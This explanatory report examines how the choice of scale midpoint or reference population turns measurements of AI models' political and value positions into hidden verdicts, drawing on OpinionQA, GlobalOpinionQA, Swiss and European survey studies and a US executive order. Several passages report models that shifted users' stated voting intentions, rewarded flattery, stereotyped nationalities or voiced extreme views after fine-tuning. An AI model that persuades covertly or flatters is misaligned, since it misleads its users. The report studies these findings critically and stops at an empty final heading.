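# Hidden verdicts in the choice of midpoint and reference population for AI value scales

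## How a model gets a position on a value scale

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, answer questions on which people disagree, such as how far a government should even out incomes or how many immigrants a country should admit. Most researchers who want to know which side the answers favour use the tools of opinion research. They give the model a questionnaire, turn its answers into numbers and report its position on a value scale, which is a line between two opposed positions on a question of value. Each end of the line is called a pole, and on the scales discussed in this report a reasonable person may hold the position at either pole.

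A position on a scale has to be measured from a reference point. Some researchers use the middle of the scale, and others use a national average or the answers of some other surveyed population. Readers easily mistake the reference point for the position the model ought to hold. When they do, a choice that looks technical has settled a question of values without any argument.

### From answers to numbers

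The World Values Survey, which has interviewed people around the world since 1981, includes an item (a question or statement in a questionnaire) on income that describes both ends of its scale. According to DataFirst's *Income equality (E035)*, a page in a South African data archive, 1 stands for making incomes more equal and 10 for having larger income differences as incentives. The scale midpoint, halfway between the two ends, is 5.5, which no respondent can choose because the answers are whole numbers. In the South African surveys from 1982 to 2013, 2,816 people picked 1, 1,736 picked 5 and 1,181 picked 6.

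Such items need some adaptation before they are put to a model. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) dropped questions about income, health and personal experience, which a model would probably decline to answer, and changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life". That left 143 questions. A model can reply with just a number or reason before giving one. Researchers then take its most likely reply, collect many replies, or read off the probability that the model assigns to each option. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used the last of these methods. Many replies, or a set of probabilities, give a response distribution, which is the share that falls on each option. The average of this distribution is the model's score on the item. If a model picks 3 a fifth of the time, 4 three fifths of the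 time and 5 a fifth of the time, its score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.

These settings can change a model's score a good deal, even before anyone chooses a reference point. Libovický measured the average squared gap between the answers of models and national populations, with all answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Between pairs of countries, the gap ranged from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). For a small model from the French company Mistral, the gap from the American answers was 0.022 when the model reasoned first and Libovický sampled many replies. With the same prompts but only the likeliest reply, it was 0.188, well above the widest gap between countries.

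Before averaging items with different answer scales, researchers convert the answers to a common range. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) subtracted the lowest possible answer from each answer and divided by the difference between the highest and lowest possible answers. A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75, which is above the midpoint of 0.5, while a 4 on a scale from 1 to 10 becomes (4 − 1) / 9, or about 0.33, which is below it.

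The direction of a scale needs the same care. In 2024, the General Social Survey asked Americans whether the government should be responsible for reducing income differences between rich and poor (*incgap1*). It coded "strongly agree" as 1 and "strongly disagree" as 5, so a higher number means less support for redistribution. Anyone who wants higher numbers to mean "further left" has to subtract each code from 6. Conventions also differ between instruments. On the Political Compass, a popular online test, economic scores rise from left to right. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), where other models grade a model's free-text replies in a role-play, scores run from −100 for the far right to 100 for the far left.

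Libovický distinguishes between scoring a model's answers with a fixed key and comparing them with data from a human population. The Political Compass uses a key. It has 62 propositions with four options each, and a formula, which its owners keep private, converts the answers into an economic and a social coordinate between −10 and +10. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and worked out the weights from the resulting coordinates. Switching from one extreme option to the other on an economic proposition moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, and the same switch on a social proposition moves the social coordinate by 0.47. A key of this sort already includes a zero point, whereas researchers who use population data have to choose a reference population, the group of people whose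 answers serve as the reference point.

### One answer, three positions

Whichever comparison a researcher chooses, the last step is a subtraction:

reported position = model score − reference point

The sign of the result therefore depends on two numbers, and only one of them describes the model. An invented example shows how the choice of the other number can change the sign. The item is like the American one on income differences, but with the codes reversed, so that 5 means strong agreement that government should reduce those differences and higher numbers are further left. The model answers 4. The scale midpoint is 3, and the average answer is 3.6 in country A and 4.4 in country B.

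| Reference point | Subtraction | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Scale midpoint, 3 | 4 − 3 = +1.0 | 1.0 left of centre |
| Average of country A, 3.6 | 4 − 3.6 = +0.4 | 0.4 left of A |
| Average of country B, 4.4 | 4 − 4.4 = −0.4 | 0.4 right of B |

All three reports are accurate. A headline writer could get "left-wing", "slightly left-wing" or "slightly right-wing" out of a single answer, and the model would not have changed a word of it. Moving the reference point from A to B shifts the reported position by 0.8, which is just the distance between the two countries. (The gap between two models on the same item does not depend on the reference point at all, since it cancels out when one subtracts one reported position from the other.)

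The invented averages are plausible. The OECD found that in 2017 a large share of people across the countries it compared agreed or strongly agreed with nearly the same statement about government and incomes. Japan was below the average, and Israel, Mexico and Turkey were in the middle of the range. A model that answers "agree" falls to the left of the scale's midpoint, as do many ordinary respondents.

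In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a voter questionnaire and placed them on a map based on the answers of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's larger chamber. Every model was to the left of the average member, but the parties closest to the average model were the Green Liberals and Die Mitte ("the centre"). The result can therefore be correctly described as either "left of parliament" or "close to the centrist parties".

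Barmettler then had leading models vote on 48 real referendums and compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations. On the questionnaire, the eight models in the comparison had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte. On the referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Barmettler warns that part of this swing comes from replacing four answer options with yes or no, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. But the direction also changed, so both the choice of items and the choice of what to compare a model with can move its position.

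### From a difference to a verdict

The procedure so far does not imply that a model should hold any particular position, but Motoki and colleagues introduce that implication when they describe their result. They asked GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, to answer 19 questions from a 2021 Pew Research Center survey as an average American would, and repeated this 200 times. They then measured how closely the answers correlated with those of left-wing Americans across the questions, with 1 meaning a perfect correlation. The coefficient was 0.752 for GPT-4's imitation and 0.447 for the real average American, so the imitation was further left. In their summary, they call this "a concerning misalignment of values between ChatGPT and the average American".

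The word "concerning" goes beyond the measurement. It is partly defensible, because playing the average American is a task with a right answer, and a model that lands elsewhere has done it badly. But a claim about ChatGPT's values, with a warning about the risks of departing from societal norms, says more than that the impersonation failed. It assumes that the average American is where a chatbot should be. A different reference point would have produced a different worry. On the same measure, the real average American also followed the left much more closely than the right (0.447 against 0.051), so a researcher who took the midpoint between the two camps as the standard would have had to call the American public biased.

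Written out in full for the invented example, the reasoning from a difference to a verdict runs like this:

1. The model's answer lies 0.4 to the left of country A's average.
2. A model ought to answer as country A does on average.
3. So the model's answer lies 0.4 to the left of where it ought to be.

Survey data and a subtraction establish how far the model is from country A, but not that it ought to match country A. An author who concludes that the model is too far left without stating that premise is making a hidden verdict, an unstated judgement that the model ought to be at the reference point. If the premise named country B instead, the same reasoning would make the model 0.4 too far right. Moving the model toward A would move it away from B, and more measurements of the model would not help decide which country it should match.

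In 1740 the Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morals tend to move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. Pigden (2011), in *Hume on Is and Ought*, explains the problem with a general rule of logic: the conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain something its premises lack, so an "ought" in the conclusion requires an "ought" in the premises. The logician Arthur Prior noticed that this rule needs a small repair. "The model answered 4" does imply that either the model answered 4 or it ought to have answered 3. But any other claim could replace the "ought" claim there, and the argument would still be valid.

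A definition can make the inference valid. In Pigden's example, "Fritz has no wife" follows from "Fritz is a bachelor" given the meaning of "bachelor". Similarly, if a researcher defines "biased" as "away from the national average", a difference between a model's score and that average does prove bias. But the word then no longer implies criticism, and the researcher still needs the missing premise to call this bias a fault.

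More data about people's choices will not show what they ought to choose either. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) applies Hume's point to AI systems trained on records of human choices. A person may choose an option out of deep conviction, on a whim, or to conform, and the record looks the same in each case. Rost (2021) notes in *To Normalize is to Impose a Requirement on an Existence*, an essay on the word "normal" in medicine, that averages also have no normative force of their own and only describe how some quality varies among people.

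The missing premise may still be true. Pigden insists that the gap between "is" and "ought" does not show that ethics lacks an objective basis. There may be good reasons to hold a model to a national average or to the middle of a scale, but somebody has to give them.

People miss the step easily because their ordinary idea of what is normal already mixes the average with the ideal. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked separate groups of people for the average, the ideal and the normal amount of various activities. People put the average amount of television at four hours a day and the normal amount at about three. In 70% of the 20 domains, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, reviews evidence that the habit starts early. Children who learned that a group commonly listened to one kind of music disapproved of a member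 who listened to another, and said things like "that's not allowed". These experiments did not involve reports on AI, but readers probably keep the habit when they see "left of the average" in such a report.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers from 2022 to 2025 on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. Many of the papers left the intended population unclear, and few justified their design choices with any theory. Much of the work reviewed is on safety and personalisation, so the review is only indirect evidence about value scales.

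A hidden verdict does the least harm where a correct answer exists. If a model gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 90 degrees, the distance from 100 is an error, and everyone knows why 100 is the reference point. Similarly, when one end of a scale is indefensible, as with whether it is acceptable to torture people for fun, the premise about where a model should stand is easy to state and hardly anyone disputes it. But people who have thought hard about redistribution come down on both sides, and no fact about incomes or survey answers makes 3, 3.6 or 4.4 the right reply. Any justification for a reference point on redistribution must therefore come from an argument about how models ought to treat questions of this kind.

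### Four views of the reference point

Writers on the subject hold four main views. Some think a human population is the right reference, because a system that talks to a public should reflect what that public thinks. Others defend the centre or equal treatment, meaning that a model handles requests from opposed sides in the same way, whether or not its own answers fall halfway between them. A more sceptical group holds that no reference point is neutral, because bias is always relative to something and every reference point belongs to some standpoint, a social and historical position from which people observe and speak. Others treat a reference point only as a coordinate for measuring positions, with no implication about where a model should be, which is close to how Debevc and colleagues recommend reading positions on the Political Compass.

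## The case for a human population as the reference point

The case for using a human population as the reference point starts from the fact that nobody has a list of correct answers on abortion or immigration, as graders do for arithmetic. Santurkar and colleagues point out that a model that takes questions from the public will still respond to these somehow, and that even a refusal expresses an opinion. The model's answers will be closer to some people's views than to others', and researchers can at least find out whose.

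Opinion surveys are good evidence for this purpose. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recruits its panel from a random sample of home addresses and tries to include households without internet access. It tests its questions in focus groups and interviews, and often starts with open-ended questions to learn what people say before fixing the options. It then weights the responses to correct for groups that are less likely to take part. Unlike the midpoint of a scale, which may be a position nobody holds, the resulting response distributions describe people's actual opinions.

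A model's opinions also already come from particular people, including those who wrote its training text, the workers who rated its replies and the company that designed it. The raters OpenAI reported for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, were mostly young White or Southeast Asian people with a college degree, and hardly any were 65 or older. Nobody chose them to represent the public. If a widely used model leans toward the views of such a group, all its users get answers with that lean. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) warn in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* that this could make people's beliefs more alike and strengthen views that already dominate.

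This argument assumes only that a widely used system should not systematically favour a few groups, not that the public is right about anything. A researcher needs data on the whole population to notice such favouritism.

### How OpinionQA scores a model

Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset to make that comparison. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys of Americans between 2017 and 2021, on topics from guns to privacy. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public and with 60 groups within it, defined by traits such as party, income, age and religion. All nine models are long obsolete, but later researchers still use the dataset and its score.

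For each question, they left out the probability that the model gave to refusing and scaled the rest to add up to 1. (Leaving out refusals is a little odd for authors who regard a refusal as an opinion, but the models tuned on human feedback seldom refused.) They then compared the result with the human response distribution using the Wasserstein distance (WD), which is the least movement that turns one distribution into the other. Moving everyone by one option counts as 1, and moving a tenth of people by one option counts as 0.1. With N options, the alignment score for a question is:

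alignment score = 1 − WD / (N − 1)

The distance reaches its maximum, N − 1, when all the people choose one end of the scale and the model always chooses the other. The score therefore runs from 0 to 1, and the authors average it over all questions.

Suppose that 10, 20, 30 and 40% of people choose options 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that a model always answers 4. Turning the people's distribution into the model's means moving 10% of them by three options, 20% by two and 30% by one:

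WD = 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.0

alignment score = 1 − 1.0 / 3 = 0.67

The model gave the most popular answer every time but scored only about 0.67. To score 1, it would have to split its answers 10, 20, 30 and 40% across the four options. A model that always gave the least popular answer, option 1, would still score 0.33, so the possible scores cover only part of the range from 0 to 1.

Counting how many options the answers move makes sense for ordered answers. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that outputs "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that outputs "not at all". A measure based only on how much the two distributions overlap would give both models the same score.

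The premise that there is no answer key fails for some items in OpinionQA. Two concern the respondent's own life: how many of the guns in their home are kept loaded, and how far they trust their spouse with money. These don't apply to a model, which has no guns or spouse. Other items call for predictions, such as whether abortion will be legal in 2050, or for partly factual judgements, such as whether shops treat Black people less fairly than white people. On these, a model that matches the public could repeat its mistakes. The argument from subjectivity therefore covers only the items on what people value.

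### What the early models showed

Each of the 60 groups was more similar in its opinions to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most models' answers matched the public's about as closely as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change match each other.

Training on human feedback made the scores lower. A base model has only learned to predict text, mostly from the internet, while a tuned model has gone through further training on human demonstrations or ratings. Among US citizens, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.790 and its tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.700. The loss was uneven across groups, as a selection of the scores shows:

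| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Postgraduate education | 0.775 | 0.716 | −0.059 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | −0.117 |

People usually summarise this result by saying that feedback made the models liberal, educated and rich. That is true of the ranking, since davinci was closer to poorer and less educated people and text-davinci-003 was closer to richer and more educated ones. But the tuned model was also further from liberals than davinci had been. It fell behind with every group in the table, and it fell least with liberals and graduates. (AI21's tuned model kept roughly the profile of a base model, so the shift depended on how a company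 did the tuning.)

The general fall happened because, on most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, which lowers its score wherever people disagree, as in the worked example. Santurkar and colleagues checked this by replacing each political group's range of answers on contentious topics with its most common answer. Measured this way, the model matched liberals and moderates well. It gave Joe Biden over 99% approval, a caricature of Democrats, who disagree with one another.

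"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" singles out people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons as groups that all the models represented poorly, but the gaps in its figures look modest. Davinci scored 0.770 with people aged 65 and over and 0.795 with adults under 30, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.698 and 0.700. Both models scored slightly lower with Orthodox Christians, whom the paper does not single out, than with Mormons. Gaps of this size are hard to interpret, especially because scores also depend on how evenly a group's answers are spread.

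Santurkar and colleagues also tried to steer the models by telling them to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of one of 22 groups. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but the models still matched some groups better than others. The group a model matched best also varied by topic. For example, text-davinci-003 was liberal overall but closest to conservatives on religion.

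### What later work finds in newer models

Scores on the same dataset changed very little over the next few years. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a nearly identical set of questions. GPT-4.1 scored 0.688 with the public overall, 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans. Text-davinci-003 had scored 0.718 with Democrats and 0.679 with Republicans.

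The difference between base and tuned models has also persisted. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave 59 of Pew's questions on economic matters to three pairs of recent open models. When the models answered as individual respondents, the base version was closer to the human answers in every pair. For the largest pair, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.443 for the base model and 0.643 for the tuned one. When the researchers asked instead what share of people would choose each option, the tuned model in that pair did better, with 0.347 against 0.460, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.267. In these models, tuning moved the answers away from the public's while generally improving estimates of what the public thinks. Outsiders cannot test whether the same holds for the leading companies' models, because those companies do not release the base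 versions.

This distinction may explain why two other results from 2026 look so different. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 could estimate percentages for groups in new opinion surveys. Of 382 group differences too large to be sampling noise, the models got the direction right for about 79 to 83%, counting an answer equal to the national figure as half right. That is much better than the 2023 steering results would suggest.

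da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, instead had models answer World Values Survey questions as people of a given country, age, education and so on. Most were open models of moderate size, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was among them. The answers were close to the survey average and nearly useless for telling groups apart. A forecaster who ignored all the personal details and gave every group the average distribution would have matched or beaten the models' accuracy in 157 of 164 tests. The surveys and measures differ between these studies, so the contrast between estimating and answering in character is only a likely explanation.

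The most direct evidence on whom current models favour comes from Europe. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked ten commercial models 47 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each, and compared each model's most frequent answer with those of 50,116 respondents. Average scores ranged from 0.607 for GPT-5.5 to 0.746 for Claude Opus 4.7. These scores measure closeness to individuals rather than to a distribution, so they can't be compared with OpinionQA scores. The models better represented richer and more educated people, and people in more western countries. Claude Opus 4.7 also had one of the highest refusal rates, at about a fifth of all attempts, so leaving refusals out of the score matters more than it did in 2023.

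### From one country to many

OpinionQA covers only the United States. Durmus, who had worked on it, led a team at the AI company Anthropic that extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. It treats each country as one population with one response distribution per question. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that this hides disagreement within countries, and call it a necessary simplification.

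They tested one Anthropic model and measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far two distributions each depart from their average. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this measure ignores the order of the answer options, so if everyone in a country strongly agrees, a model that always says "agree" gets the same score as one that always says "strongly disagree".

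In the default condition, the authors asked the model the survey questions in English, as the survey had worded them, without mentioning a country. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The authors think this is probably because most of the training text was in English and most of the people who rated the model's replies were North Americans. English is hardly a neutral setting for a worldwide comparison, so they also asked the questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The answers still weren't most similar to those of people who speak these languages. For example, the model's answers in Russian were more similar to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

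Naming a country had more effect, and sometimes too much. About 31% of both Americans and Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave this answer 0.8% of the time by default, and 73.9% of the time when the researchers asked how someone from Russia would respond. Its answers became more similar to Russians' overall, but on this question it replaced an unusually permissive answer with a stereotype.

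Unlike OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA has no single reference population. It measures a model's similarity to each country separately, and Durmus and colleagues treat uneven results as a sign of possible bias. But it is not obvious what good results would look like, since countries differ and a model equally close to all of them would match none exactly. Durmus and colleagues say that they make no definitive claims about the ideal level of representation. Yet they also say that they want to measure whether models "under- or over-represent certain perspectives", which makes sense only if there is a right level of representation for each perspective.

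### A probe in the language of a benchmark

Santurkar and colleagues give a similar warning. They describe OpinionQA as a probe for finding out whose opinions a model reflects and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". They point out that a model that matched the public perfectly would also copy its prejudices, and that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. By their definition, alignment always depends on whom the model is compared with.

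An experiment by Graham and colleagues shows what can happen if a developer ignores the warning. They trained GPT-4.1 on 200 sober, factually defensible answers to economic questions, written from a right-wing point of view. The model's overall OpinionQA score rose from 0.688 to 0.708. Its score with Republicans rose from 0.662 to 0.703, while its score with Democrats barely changed. A developer who wanted a more representative model would have seen this as an improvement. But when the researchers asked the model open questions about its views of various groups of people, 28% of its replies contained extreme views, compared with none of the original model's. Another version, trained on balanced answers, also scored 0.708, so the overall score did not distinguish between the two.

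The OpinionQA paper's vocabulary is less careful than its warning. "Representative" is defensible, because statisticians use it as a neutral term for a sample that resembles the population. "Misaligned" is harder to read as neutral, since AI researchers also use it for models that act against human wishes. The paper reports "substantial misalignment", calls the newer models "worse" than the older ones, and expresses the hope that users will flag "representation failures". A reader who takes these words at face value will be left with a hidden verdict that the paper explicitly disowns.

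They have a partial defence. Developers had presented feedback training as a way to make models more aligned with people, so it was fair to test that and to say that, on this measure, the models had got worse. But this does not justify Santurkar's comment about the models, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), that "They should be more closely aligned." In the same article, Santurkar says that the team takes no view on whether the various leanings are good or bad, and that nobody should optimise for the dataset. These statements are difficult to reconcile. If models should be closer to public opinion, then a higher score is an improvement, at least up to some limit, and that claim needs a justification.

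### What could make a population the standard

One possible reason is democratic legitimacy. In a democracy the public settles many contested questions, and the staff of an AI company have no mandate to settle them instead. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) opposes aligning AI with aggregated preferences, but it fairly presents the argument that democratically negotiated norms have a legitimacy that principles drawn up out of public view lack.

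But answering a survey differs from voting on how a chatbot should behave. Pew asked respondents what they thought about guns, not what a chatbot should say about them, and a person can favour strict gun laws and still want a chatbot to stay out of the argument. The respondents also did not debate the matter, and they have no way to reverse the result.

When researchers ask people directly what they want from AI, the answers do not much resemble a request for the average opinion. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed descriptions by 1,500 people in 75 countries of how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and no other value reached 25%. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted to hear unpopular views. The respondents were English-speaking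 online workers who wrote about 40 words each, so their answers are first thoughts rather than considered judgements. Still, the answers suggest that people's political opinions are a poor guide to what they would decide about AI. Survey data alone do not give democratic backing to the national average as a standard for chatbots, but a vote by a parliament or a citizens' assembly to adopt it would.

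Fair representation is a better reason, because there is evidence of the unfairness it is meant to fix. Wightman and colleagues found that current models are closer to the values of people with more money and education. One can reasonably object to that without deciding who is right. But matching a population may not help the people whose values models reflect least.

Suppose 60% of a country holds one view and 40% the opposite. A model that gives the most common answer leaves out the minority view. A model that gives the average answer takes a position that nobody holds. A model that reproduces the distribution gives the minority view to a random four in ten users and the majority view to the rest, which is fair across all users but strange for each of them.

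da Silva and colleagues found a version of this problem in practice. They trained six models on Mexican survey data, which brought the average answer closer to the Mexican one by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a combined measure that also covers the differences among groups of Mexicans, the models got slightly worse, by 0.010. A Mexican whose views are unusual for Mexico gained nothing from this. Fairness between groups is therefore a good reason to look for a lean toward a few of them and to ask where it came from. It is a much weaker reason to make the average a target.

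Humility is another reason to use a human population. Developers who distrust their own judgement on abortion or taxes might prefer to defer to many people, whose individual quirks partly cancel out. This reduces any one team's influence on any one answer, but the team still chooses the population and how to combine its answers. Wightman and colleagues, for example, did not weight countries by number of inhabitants, because they did not want large countries to drive the results. That is sensible for a study, but as a rule for chatbots it would give a person in Iceland far more influence than a person in Germany.

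Spizzirri similarly objects to methods that assume people's values fit a single numerical ranking and then estimate that ranking from data. The assumption is itself a commitment about values, although it looks like a modelling choice. Spizzirri also cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there is no special reason to treat an average over people who rank these values differently as correct.

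### When the population is wrong

The obvious objection to any population standard is that populations can be wrong, and Kazeev and Phan argue this forcefully. They want developers to train AI for competence, subject to requirements of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which they call a floor that no majority may override.

Their examples are uncomfortable for anyone who wants models to reflect local opinion faithfully. In surveys, majorities across much of the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa and parts of Eurasia reject homosexuality, and the authors estimate that these countries have well over two billion adults. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable. A model aligned with such a population would have to reflect these views or count as biased by its own standard.

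Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that people commonly get jobs through personal connections, but they are describing what happens, and many of them may resent it. The paper also notes that around 80% of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month, but only about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary, so a model aligned with world opinion would side with critics of physical punishment. Finally, the paper argues that human approval rewards flattery over truth, but its evidence comes from people rating a model's replies on the spot, which is different from answering a survey question about taxes.

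Several clear counterexamples refute the claim that matching a population is right in itself, but a defender of the population standard can accept this. Democracies let majorities decide most things but protect some rights from majority rule. A developer could likewise rule out certain positions and follow the public on the rest. According to Kazeev and Phan, leading proposals for representing diverse values already include limits of this kind.

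The case then depends on where the limits go, and the paper's test for setting them has a problem. Under that test, the floor does not apply to a value if no external benchmark shows which side is correct and both sides are compatible with accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness. Growth against conservation and individualism against collectivism pass this test. But the authors also say that gender roles have no external benchmark, and they plainly do not want models to adopt the majority view of gender roles everywhere. Lawfulness will not protect gay people in the 67 countries that criminalise consensual same-sex activity, even if it means, as the authors intend, applying rules predictably rather than obeying every statute. The intuition that these majorities are wrong is sound, but it rests on moral claims about equality and harm that the floor does not contain. Some such claim is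 needed whether one accepts or rejects a majority view.

The objection has much less force for scales on which a reasonable person may hold either end. Kazeev and Phan say that models should adapt to people's differences on such questions, and that ignoring those differences would be incompetent. Someone who asks for career advice in a society where adult children support their parents should not get an answer that assumes otherwise. But on legitimate disagreements, Kazeev and Phan want the model to set out the range of reasonable views, and they do not recommend moving it to the local average. Survey data would help with this because they show which views people hold and how many people hold them. A model can report both without adopting the average as its own position.

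## The case for the centre and for equal treatment of both sides

A model that sets out the range of views without adopting any is already close to what defenders of the centre want. They start from the premise that both poles are legitimate, however many people hold views near each one. If a reasonable person can hold either position, they argue, a tool that serves everyone has no grounds for favouring one, because the minority has the same claim on it as the majority.

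*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) collects the reasons for political neutrality before arguing against its strict form. A neutral system leaves people free to make up their own minds and respects their views equally. It is also hard to know which view is best, which is a reason not to push one. People already expect neutrality from other institutions that serve the public, such as universities and government.

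The number of users makes the argument stronger. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, describes an experiment from early 2024 in which people discussed politics with several models. The conversations made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. That is more than Donald Trump's lead in the popular vote later that year. What people say they will do after a chat is weaker evidence than how they vote, and Stray adds that the shift alone does not prove bias, since people should change their minds when they hear a better argument. But a company that cannot tell whether its model persuaded people with good arguments or subtly pushed them has a reason to keep the model's opinions out of the conversation.

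The large AI companies say they agree. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens with the statement that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". A Google spokesperson told the Washington Post much the same about Gemini, according to *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). The article also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in 2023 to make the default ChatGPT as neutral as possible, while conceding that "neutral" means different things to different people.

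### The American government's demand

The most powerful supporter of neutral models is the US government. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into the outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, so the order tolerates some slant if the buyer can see it.

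The order does not define "neutral", and it mentions no scale, midpoint or population. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of a dogma, and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism under it. It gives no example from the right. Some of the problems it cites would bother people of any party, such as an image model that changed the race of the Founding Fathers. But Americans disagree about whether systemic racism is a fact or a doctrine, and the order openly takes a side on that before it calls for neutrality.

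*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, turned the order into purchasing rules. New contracts for language models must include the two principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. The rules expire in December 2027 unless the office extends them. They exempt national security systems but encourage agencies to apply the principles there too. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documentation and may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". The memo doesn't set a score that a model has to reach.

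The Department of Energy (2026) covered the rules in an acquisition letter in May. The Pentagon followed in October with contract templates and a reminder that compliance is mandatory, as Harper reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contractors get 15 business days to respond when the department decides that an output may break the rules and notifies them.

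### How slanted the models look to Americans

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, let the public make such decisions. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, as Harrison (2025) explains in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. They then showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. Respondents compared answers head to head and judged their slant, producing 180,126 evaluations, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

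One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that it should, because human life is always valuable and people deserve a second chance. The answer left out victims' families and the possibility of deterrence, and respondents saw it as left-leaning. A Google model instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

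On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in those of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was the largest, four times that of Google's. Models from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its lack of bias, had the second-largest. When Hall and colleagues repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, respondents saw the most slant in xAI's Grok, and only Gemini did not look noticeably left-leaning. Hall (2025) reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats still saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models.

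The agreement between the parties is the best evidence in the study. If only Republicans had complained, partisanship could have explained the result. The researchers also chose questions that depend mostly on values, so respondents were probably not mistaking facts for slant.

A short instruction to be neutral made the answers look less slanted, especially to Republicans. Respondents also rated the neutral answers as better and trusted them more. These answers contained more words like "balance", "complex" and "careful consideration", so the effect may have come partly from word choice. A model could learn to sound balanced without treating the weaker-sounding side more fairly, and the ratings might not show this.

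The zero in this study is the point where Americans, on average, see no slant, so measuring the centre through people's perceptions still requires choosing a reference population. Hall accepts this and argues that the public's judgement is a more legitimate basis for a default than the judgement of governments or technology executives.

### Problems with the middle

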